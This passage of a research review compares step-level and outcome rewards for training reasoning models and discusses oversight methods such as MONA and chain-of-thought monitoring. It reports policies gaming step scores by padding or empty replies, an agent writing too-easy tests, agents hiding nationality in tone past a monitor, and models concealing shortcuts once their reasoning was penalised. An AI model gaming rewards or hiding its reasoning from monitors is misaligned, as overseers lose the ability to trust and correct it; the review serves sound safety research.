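DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses the same weakness. That weakness isn't inevitable, since some judges trained only on outcomes became much better at finding wrong steps in mathematics, where success depends closely on the steps being right. A preference between two essays can depend on almost anything, so in that case a correct verdict is weaker evidence that the judge had good reasons.

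Even experts disagree widely when they grade legal reasoning. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers German law, the highest and lowest human marks for the same solution differed by 23.9 raw points on average. Two of six model judges agreed with the human reviewers well enough to replace a randomly chosen one, but only on solutions written by people. When one of these judges, GPT-5.4-mini, graded solutions written by language models, it failed a similar test against an expert's marks. Its correlation with human marks on whether the result was correct also fell from 0.76 to 0.62. These results matter for reinforcement learning because the judge would be grading model-written answers.

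## Label errors and exploited step scores as rival explanations

DeepSeek blamed unreliable labels and reward hacking as well as the difficulty of defining a step. Experiments that keep the step boundaries fixed can help separate these explanations. If new labels or a new way of combining the scores fixes a process reward in such an experiment, the boundaries were not the main problem.

### Labels from rollouts, a model and people

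In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues split 860,000 solutions into steps at blank lines and labelled every step twice, once using eight rollouts and once by prompting Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels, and two more on public data, one using *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels and the other using PRM800K's human labels.

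| Labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two models in the middle rows were trained on the same solutions, divided into the same steps, so the labels alone account for the 6.4-point gap between them on ProcessBench. The model trained on human labels scored highest with the least data, but it was trained on different solutions, so that comparison is less controlled.

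On best-of-8, the order of the last three rows reverses, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) beats all four models. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N checks only final answers, so it penalizes a reward model for correctly marking down a response that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Several released models seem to have shifted towards scoring answers rather than steps. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

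Rollout labels are weak on solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step, because they mark a step as correct if the answer still comes out right, as in the false cancellation. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the wrong step in only 3.8% of such solutions, averaged over ProcessBench's four sets of problems, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only solutions where the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A model trained on the filtered data did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. Hard labels were clearly better than soft labels after filtering, although the two had performed about equally before.

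Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while an early version trained on rollout labels scored 40.2. Both started from the same language model and used the same definition of a step, splitting at blank lines, so the 33-point gain came from labels and data. By comparison, self-marked chunks raised the score of StepWiser's smaller judge by 3.7 to 5.2 points on the same benchmark. The final model's best-of-8 accuracy was 67.6%, 1.4 points above the majority vote, so a large improvement in error detection again produced only a small gain in choosing answers.

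*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also found that cheap substitutes for step labels work poorly for finding errors. A reward model trained on pseudo-labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and Zhang and colleagues' model, which had far more step-level supervision, had the best overall result.

### How often experts agree on the first wrong step

Human labels are the standard for judging other labels, but people disagree too. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions. Three experts looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous on the remaining solutions.

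| Problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Counting the discarded solutions as well, the first three experts were unanimous on a little under half of everything they read.

Much of this disagreement comes from the difficulty of the mathematics. A language model had already divided all the solutions into steps in the same way, yet the annotators' agreement fell steadily as the problems got harder. The annotators reported hesitating when they weren't sure of the right approach. Harder problems also have longer solutions, with more steps to disagree about.

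Difficulty alone can't explain the disagreement, though. People with doctoral training don't struggle with grade-school arithmetic, yet they disagreed on over a third of the flawed GSM8K solutions and seldom on the sound ones. Most likely, they saw the same mistake but placed it at different lines, for instance at the line containing a misreading of the problem or at the first line with a calculation based on it.

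*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of such near misses. Six annotators read 18 solutions to very hard physics questions, each divided into numbered steps by the model that wrote it. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement to 64.3%. So about 21% of pairs chose neighbouring steps, as they would if an error straddled a boundary. Another 36% differed by more than one step, which a blurred boundary can't easily explain.

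The annotators' discussions suggested another cause. They disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and drops it. Yeadon and colleagues settled on a rule that an abandoned approach is not an error, but a false claim made while exploring is. The rule defines what counts as an error without changing how the reasoning is divided into steps.

Answer keys contain errors too. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions closely and found that the published answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible. An outcome reward based on those answers would have rewarded a model for matching the errors.

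Agents provide a check because their steps have clear boundaries. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators per run looked for the step that decided a failure. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 on one benchmark but 0.67 on longer runs with more code. Language models had suggested labels beforehand, which may have raised their agreement. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports agreement of 0.73 for a similar task with coding agents. With clear boundaries, agreement can thus be very high on some tasks, but it is lower on long, technical ones.

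All of these studies fixed the step boundaries before anyone read the solutions. They show how much disagreement remains when the boundaries are fixed, but not how much more there would be otherwise. Zheng and colleagues evidently expected considerably more, since they redivided every solution first.

### Earning reward by writing more steps

Reward hacking can work through the boundaries themselves. Suppose a sound solution has four steps that score 0.9 each. If training adds the scores, the solution earns 3.6. Adding six trivial steps, each a harmless remark that scores 0.95, raises the total to 9.3, although the policy has solved nothing more. Taking the average doesn't remove the incentive, since it rises from 0.90 to 0.93. (If each step earned only the change in value it brought, the trivial steps would earn nothing.)

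Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented a policy that learned to exploit step scores. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward for correct answers plus the scores of a process reward model. The policy began to write steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Solve.", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. As its responses grew longer, it produced steps of a single word or emoji. One such response earned a total reward of 146. In their main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5, so six trivial steps at 0.95 each would have earned more than a correct answer.

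The reward model was trained on rollouts, which helps explain why it gave empty remarks high scores. An empty remark doesn't lower the chance of success, so a value label marks it as acceptable. The label is correct as a measure of that chance, and the mistake is to reward every such step separately.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. "Clip" replaces each score $r_k$ with $\min(r_k - \eta, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold, so a step gets a negative reward if it scores below $\eta$ and zero otherwise. "Delta" subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, with adjustments at the end of the solution. The rewards from any step onwards then add up to that step's score, however many steps follow. In the example above, Delta gives a total of 0.9 with or without the padding.

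| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| With a learned outcome reward | 30.6% |
| With process scores | 11.2% |
| With process scores and Clip | 30.3% |
| With process scores and Delta | 30.7% |
| With process scores, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The remedies worked without new labels or new boundaries. But all they bought, beyond undoing the damage, was 0.9 points over checking answers.

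Gao and colleagues also tested *DeepSeekMath*'s way of normalizing step scores before adding them. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the training data and 12.4% after five. This isn't a replication, because they used a different training algorithm, but the drop suggests how a method that succeeds in a short run could do poorly with more training.

### Crediting the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model on PRM800K and compared the usual sum of its scores with their own method, PURE, which approximates the minimum. Both methods used the same reward model, human labels and rule for dividing steps.

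When step scores were summed, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach the problem, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it might make mistakes. Using the minimum step score instead raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a run that used only answer checks. Training with process rewards also took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH.

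This is the best evidence for reward hacking as a separate explanation, since changing one formula turned a collapse into a success. It also shows that human labels don't prevent hacking.

The repair stopped working around update 270, when process rewards kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you." or with nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows, and it gave these empty openings high scores.

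In another failure, the opposite of padding, the policy ended up writing each response as a single long step, so the process reward model functioned as an outcome reward model. This happened in a variant that compared each response with the average score per step of the others, which penalized responses with many steps more than those with few.

Cheng and colleagues reported their best result, 53.3%, when they added answer checks for a tenth of the problems. This figure deserves some caution because nine-tenths of the gain over answer checks alone came from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. Still, combining process rewards with answer checks kept training stable for longer than using process rewards alone.

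Answer checks can fail as well. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in this mixture, training collapsed at update 365. A few updates earlier, long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer had started to appear. Both the answer check and the process reward model, whose training data contained no such repetition, accepted them.

### Attempts and failures in 2026

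Later work doesn't confirm that a few answer checks are enough. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also combined process rewards with answer checks on 10% of the data. Every policy trained against a supervised reward model ended up hacking it, and the checks neither reliably improved the result nor delayed the hacking. With a reward model trained without supervision, Qwen2.5-7B hacked the reward in a milder way, by writing one correct step, which scored well, and then stopping. Padding, merging and stopping early all let a policy control how many steps are scored.

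Policies can also exploit step scores when the boundaries between steps are clear. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video by calling tools, and a judge scored each turn. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept inspecting footage and gathering evidence, which the judge scored highly, and often ran out of turns before producing a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 eased the problem. The agents kept the useful habits and then trained on outcomes alone.

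The same thing happened where the scored unit wasn't a reasoning step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward declined. The remedy was to have the judge check for repeated arguments first.

Some newer designs give the policy less to exploit. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge only to pick out a stretch of an agent's work that may have been decisive, and assigns credit based on fresh continuations from that point. The policy gets no reward for a favorable judgment alone, and a badly placed boundary wastes some computation but doesn't produce a false reward. The method had the best average result among those compared in three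 agent environments, with modest overhead.

In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to PURE's use of the minimum step score because the lowest score in a long trace may belong to a detour that the model later abandoned. They instead combine the step scores into one reward for the whole response, giving important steps more weight and penalizing responses with many steps. Training cost $38 and raised their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the 2024 AIME from 28.7% to 36.7%.

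Their formula removes the incentive to pad but creates an incentive to merge steps. Four steps at 0.9 give a reward of 0.47, and adding the six trivial steps lowers it to about 0.36. If the policy merged the four steps into one that still scored 0.9, the reward would rise to 0.69. The reward therefore still depends on where the policy puts its line breaks, although a larger weight on correct answers limits this effect and the paper reports no merging.

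Some ways of combining scores are more robust. *ExpRL* (2026) gives its judge a reference solution to compare with the policy's work. It tried three ways of turning the scores of partial solutions into credit for each segment, and they produced similar results. Each measures a score against some reference point, such as the previous score, so none rewards the policy simply for adding segments.

Process rewards can even prevent a collapse. *Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on geometry problems, one with credit for each step and one without. The copy without step credit peaked, declined, and collapsed after its responses suddenly grew longer. The other improved gradually and stayed stable. Process rewards therefore have a strong tendency to cause hacking, but DeepSeek goes too far in saying that they "inevitably" do. The 2026 experiments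 with reported model sizes used models of only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, however, so they can't show that the remedies would work in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

### Formal proofs, where a program checks each step

If vague steps were the main obstacle, process rewards should do best in formal proof. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean's grammar fixes where a tactic begins and ends, and Lean checks whether the tactic is valid. The check therefore doesn't rely on annotators, who could disagree, or on a learned scorer, which a model could exploit.

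In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter prover. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets a reward of −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones get −0.1. In a successful proof, each tactic gets 1. The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on two benchmarks.

| Training reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
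|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Whole proof and tactics | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Adding tactic rewards raised the score on MiniF2F by 1.3 points but did not improve it on ProofNet. With a second prover, the MiniF2F gain was 0.4 points, which is within the noise. For the first prover, tactic rewards alone were no better than whole-proof rewards, even though the size of the tactic rewards depends partly on whether the proof succeeded.

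Kim and Yun point out that a valid tactic need not bring the proof any closer to completion. A prover can rewrite an equation and then rewrite it back, and Lean will accept both moves. Lean's correctness labels are perfect, but they don't measure progress.

Even with exact steps, the developers had to decide which tokens in each step should receive credit. They got their best MiniF2F result, 59.2%, by crediting only the first token of each tactic, which names the command. Spreading the credit over the whole tactic lowered the result to 57.8%, which eliminated the advantage over whole-proof rewards.

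*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports no obvious improvement from rewards based on a proof's structure, including how many tactics it uses and how powerful they are.

ByteDance's large-scale training used whole-proof rewards. *Seed-Prover* (2025) received 1 for a proved statement and 0 otherwise, with a penalty that encouraged it to state lemmas (intermediate results) before the main theorem. Its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), received 1 for a complete proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else. Over more than 1,000 updates, its success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The full system, which also searches and breaks problems into lemmas, solved 88% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 undergraduate competition problems.

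Seed-Prover 1.5 uses feedback on its steps as information rather than as reward. It submits one lemma at a time, reads Lean's response, and stores the lemmas that pass. The policy can learn from a failed lemma within the same attempt, but it receives no reward for each lemma that succeeds. ByteDance also removed training problems that the starting model could never prove, which are the ones where partial credit could help most. ByteDance reports no run with step rewards, so the result shows that they weren't necessary, but not whether they would have helped.

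A separate model in the same system drafts the list of lemmas, and its reward does depend on the division. It receives 1 only if it proposes at least three lemmas, Lean accepts the structure, and a language-model judge rates the plan highly enough. A fourth or fifth lemma adds no reward, so the rule does not encourage padding beyond three.

Lean can check a proof's validity perfectly, but rating progress still requires a fallible judge. *IneqAgent* (2026), which searches for proofs of inequalities and checks them in Lean, asks a language model to rate how much each revision advances the proof. To guard against padding, it instructs the model not to reward longer text, cosmetic edits or unsupported claims.

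### Which explanation fits which failure

Reward hacking is the best explanation for why training runs collapse. Cheng and colleagues produced a collapse and then removed it by changing only how the step scores were combined, and Gao and colleagues did much the same with a different reward model. Unreliable labels better explain why reward models overlook wrong steps, since changing the labels improved error detection far more than changing the step boundaries has.

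How a solution is divided into steps affects training mostly through reward hacking. If line breaks separate the steps, the policy controls how many scores it receives and can add steps to collect more reward. A more faithful definition of a step wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because trivial but complete steps satisfy most definitions. A reward that doesn't grow with the number of steps removes the incentive to add them, even if the definition of a step remains unsettled.

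Repaired process rewards beat answer checks by only 0.9 points for Gao and colleagues, 1.0 for PURE without answer checks, and 1.3 for Kim and Yun's first prover on MiniF2F with 64 attempts. Label errors and exploited step scores don't explain why these margins are so small. The most likely reason is that an exact check of the result already works well, which DeepSeek left out of its list of three reasons.

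DeepSeek's failure is harder to attribute to either cause, because the company published neither its labels nor its rule for combining scores. *DeepSeekMath* added up the rewards of all later steps. If DeepSeek kept that rule for its R1 experiments, the model could have raised its reward by padding its responses, which had room for hundreds of steps.

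## What the dispute means for overseeing how AI systems reason

Most experiments with process rewards measure how often a model gets the right answer, but researchers have had three different goals in supervising its reasoning. The first is credit assignment, which means identifying the parts of a response that the policy should repeat. The second is finding errors, so that a reader can see where a solution goes wrong. The third is oversight, which aims to ensure that an AI system reaches its results by reasoning that people understand and endorse. Of the three goals, oversight is harmed most when nobody can define a step.

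### Where the oversight aim comes from

Uesato and colleagues concluded from their 2022 experiments that outcome feedback tends to suit tasks whose results can be evaluated reliably and completely, and that process feedback suits most others. They also discussed reasons for using process feedback that experiments had not yet supported.

The research organisation Ought made oversight its main argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). The essay contrasts systems built from understandable sub-tasks, where people supervise each piece of reasoning directly, with systems optimized end to end for their final results. One of its examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had not watched many similar telescopes succeed.

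Ought preferred process for two reasons. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over several decades, provide no usable outcomes to train on. And a capable system could learn to game any outcome measure, for instance by compromising the sensors that feed it. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Lightman and colleagues also argued on safety grounds in 2023 that rewarding steps trains a model directly to follow reasoning that people endorse, while an outcome reward can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to succeed. Their experiments didn't test this safety benefit. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, suggests that process supervision may be both more accurate and more aligned than outcome supervision if the findings hold outside mathematics.

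### What each aim loses without steps

Credit assignment loses the least, because value labels don't need well-formed steps and a poor cut mostly makes the credit noisier.

Without fixed steps, locating errors becomes somewhat less precise. A judge that evaluates a whole proof can still quote the faulty line, but correctness labels have to apply to units that can be right or wrong. Benchmarks such as ProcessBench also need fixed steps to compare judges with experts.

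Oversight suffers most when steps are hard to define, because a person can approve a piece of reasoning only if it makes sense to judge it separately. Ought says the fundamental problem is how to reduce long tasks to short, "independently meaningful" ones. Its main example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, asks of each study whether it was a randomized trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable, discards the weak studies and summarizes the rest. A person can check whether a study was randomized without following the rest of the review, but can't sensibly approve a block of text that begins halfway through an inference.

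Ought's sub-tasks are defined before the work starts, whereas a process reward model usually scores reasoning that someone has divided into steps afterwards. DeepSeek's trouble with free-form reasoning therefore doesn't rule out Ought's approach, but a designer, or the system itself, has to find a good decomposition first. This is easy for a routine literature review and much harder for a task that nobody yet knows how to do.

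Value labels can't replace a person's judgment of whether a step is acceptable. Suppose an agent selling insurance makes a misleading remark that frightens a customer and makes a sale more likely. Rollouts from that point will often end in a sale, so the remark gets a high value label. The label is accurate, but a person reading the conversation would still object to the remark. Rewarding each step for the change in value doesn't help, because the total of those changes still ranks conversations as an outcome reward would.

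Value labels also require a way to check whether a rollout reached the right answer, and a forecast about the 2050s can't be checked yet. The labels are therefore easiest to get where, by the rule of Uesato and colleagues, outcome feedback is usually adequate anyway.

### Approval instead of consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that takes the idea of approval literally. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA keeps step $t$'s own reward $r_t$, drops the rewards of later steps from its credit and adds an overseer's judgment of the step:

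$$G_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t + a_t.$$

The approval $a_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much step $t$ improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may look far ahead but doesn't wait to see the outcome. An agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is worth taking. The agent gains nothing from a step that prepares a later trick unless the overseer recognises that step as useful.

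Adding step scores to ordinary training doesn't provide this protection. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if later rewards still count toward earlier steps, the agent learns a process that both looks good and earns a high final reward, which it can do by hiding the part that looks bad.

They demonstrated this with simulated loan applications and a Gemini 1.5 Flash model. The task had two steps:

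1. The agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality. A second model, the monitor, penalizes any mention of it, even an indirect one.
2. The agent sees only the rewritten text and decides whether to approve the loan.

The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent could therefore earn more reward by getting information about nationality past the monitor. They trained five copies with ordinary reinforcement learning and five with MONA, using the same rewards and penalties for both.

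Both kinds of agent learned to avoid the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. But the ordinarily trained agents made better decisions than is possible without knowing the applicants' nationality, and their scores dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA agents scored about as well as is possible without that information, and changing the nationality made no difference to them.

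The ordinarily trained agents had hidden the information in their tone. One applicant, a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, wanted to borrow $5,000. In its summary, the agent described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the agent warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Each sentence would pass as an ordinary remark about a loan, so a process reward model checking one sentence at a time would be unlikely to penalize either.

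In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still encoded nationality in its tone without mentioning it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality before this training. The penalty therefore can't be the whole reason for the concealment, and the later reward for correct decisions made the hidden information worth using.

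Farquhar and colleagues also tested a variation that bears directly on value labels. They kept MONA's short horizon but based the approval on a rollout, in which a frozen copy of the decision maker read the agent's summary and ruled on the loan. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, which swayed the frozen copy. The researchers therefore exclude step feedback derived from observed consequences, and they cite *Math-Shepherd* among the methods this rules out. Value labels are cheap to produce and insensitive to step boundaries because they are derived from observed outcomes, which also disqualifies them for this kind of oversight.

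### Why long steps are risky

MONA removes the incentive to coordinate across steps but does not address planning within a single step. The loan task illustrates this limit if a developer merges its two steps. The table gives the average credit each kind of summary would receive if a correct decision earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and neither summary drew a penalty.

| Summary | Ordinary training | MONA, two steps | MONA, one merged step |
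|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves nationality out | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Hints at nationality | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

When the summary and the decision are separate steps, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer the hint. When they are merged into one step, they share a reward, so the hint increases the agent's reward just as it does in ordinary training. An overseer could still prevent this by spotting the hint, but MONA is meant to work even when the overseer misses it.

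Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. This might allow long steps for a weak agent, but they expect the limit for a strongly superhuman one to be tight and hard to know in advance.

An agent can cheat even within one small step. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but far too easy. MONA prevented that, but an agent could still cheat entirely within the second step by having its program recognise each test and return the expected output. The researchers consider such tricks easier to detect than plans spread over several steps.

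MONA may also make an agent less capable, because the agent gets no approval for a good move if the overseer can't foresee why it will work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which top players first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they would rather see monitored more. They present it as preparation for agents whose plans people can't follow. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so it remains unclear how well MONA would work over hundreds of steps.

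MONA can use a looser definition of a step than the one DeepSeek was looking for. A step can end anywhere, as long as an overseer can judge the reasoning and actions since the previous step ended. For agents, many steps can end at tool calls. But if nobody can divide the reasoning within a long turn into parts that make sense separately, the overseer has to judge the whole turn, which leaves the agent a lot of room to plan.

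### Reading a trace without rewarding it

Developers can also supervise a model's reasoning by reading it without including it in the reward. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace and flags suspicious behaviour. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

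Such a monitor can give one verdict on an entire trace, so it doesn't need a definition of a step. Its task is also simpler than a process reward model's, because it only has to detect signs of misconduct in the trace, not judge whether each step is valid. Those signs are often explicit when a model exploits a flaw in its task, and Korbak and colleagues quote traces with phrases such as "Let's hack".

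They give two reasons why a trace can be revealing. On hard tasks, a model may need to write its reasoning down because the text serves as its working memory. On easier tasks, it may do so out of habit. Training only on outcomes puts no direct pressure on the trace to look good, so a model penalized for showing bad intentions in its answers may still reveal them in its reasoning.

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, tested monitors on coding agents that cheated at their tasks. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o also successfully monitored o3-mini, a more capable reasoning model. This is encouraging for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, but it depends on the agent continuing to write down what it is doing. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior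 harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

OpenAI also tried putting the monitor's verdict into the reward, so that the agent would learn not to cheat. Light optimization produced agents that were more capable and better behaved, but with heavier optimization, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

### Google's accidental penalty

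*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

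Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of terms related to reward hacking. Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty on the thoughts caused the model's silence about its hacks in the first run.

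As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and mentioned 89 of them. If shortcuts rose in line with the associated features, it took about 126 at the end and mentioned 80. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth. Most of the 61% drop would then come from traces that still mentioned the shortcut but used fewer telltale words. A developer who tracked those words would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse.

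A monitor reading these traces at the end of the run could still have caught nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts if it understood every mention. The penalty weakened the evidence in the traces, and we don't know how much weaker it would have become in a longer run or a larger model.

### Whether better steps would help

The case for better steps starts from tasks whose results nobody can check. Without reliable outcomes, developers have to train a model to do such tasks well by judging and rewarding the work itself. Reading traces for signs of misconduct doesn't provide that training. Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision might let developers supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate and might make models reason more safely. They find it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of it could substantially improve alignment. They think a developer could reasonably accept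 a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

Clearer steps should also make traces easier to read. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the trace may omit relevant information, it may state the information in a form that others can't easily understand, or the monitor may misjudge information that is stated clearly. Writing the trace in self-contained steps could help with illegible reasoning and mistaken monitors, because a reader could check one claim at a time, but it can't restore information that the model never wrote down.

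That omission is the main worry about training on steps. A process reward model with accurate correctness labels penalizes the false cancellation in the tank solution. The policy could respond by learning to simplify fractions properly, or it could drop the explanation and write only "16/64 = 1/4", which is a complete and true step. The scorer would give that step full marks, and a reader would no longer know that the model had struck out the sixes. A better definition of a step wouldn't help, because this step already begins and ends in the right place.

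Whether the policy hides the trick or abandons it depends partly on how much the task requires written reasoning. A model can simplify a small fraction without writing anything down, so it loses nothing by hiding the method, but a long calculation or an elaborate plan is harder to carry out without written steps. Korbak and colleagues therefore put more trust in monitoring when a harmful act would require extended reasoning, although they warn that a model might eventually learn to disguise that reasoning too.

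The evidence doesn't show that rewarding reasoning always makes it less informative. OpenAI's monitor and Google's penalty both targeted signs of misconduct, which a model can remove by leaving them out of its written reasoning. A model can't earn a reward for valid algebra by writing nothing, as long as the reward doesn't also favour empty or shortened responses. The silent cancellation shows that leaving out a step can still improve the score, but neither the OpenAI nor the Google experiment measured how often this happens with ordinary step scores.

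*Monitorability Is Trainable* provides a more direct counterexample. It describes models trained with an objective meant to make their reasoning more useful for predicting their behaviour. Monitorability improved across settings, whether or not the models' traces had already become less informative. The paper also connects these improvements to more faithful reasoning. It leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. But the result suggests that what a reward encourages matters more than whether it is based on the trace. Dividing the reasoning more carefully while still punishing every admission of a shortcut wouldn't necessarily have the same benefit.

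Leaving the reasoning trace out of the reward isn't complete protection either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on toy environments, reports that penalizing a model for admitting in its output that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning, even when the omitted fact was relevant to completing the task. A judge that scores only a finished proof could therefore still affect what the model writes beforehand. Korbak and colleagues also note that developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may, over many training runs, select for models whose cheating the monitor misses.

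These trade-offs all assume that the model reasons in text. Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in 2025 that new architectures might let models reason at length in their internal activations. Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model reasoned less in visible text than its predecessors. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that the model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that departs from the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. If such models become normal, there will be less text to divide into steps and less for a monitor to read. An overseer could still approve or reject an agent's actions one at a time, since those remain visible, but would know less about what the agent was planning.
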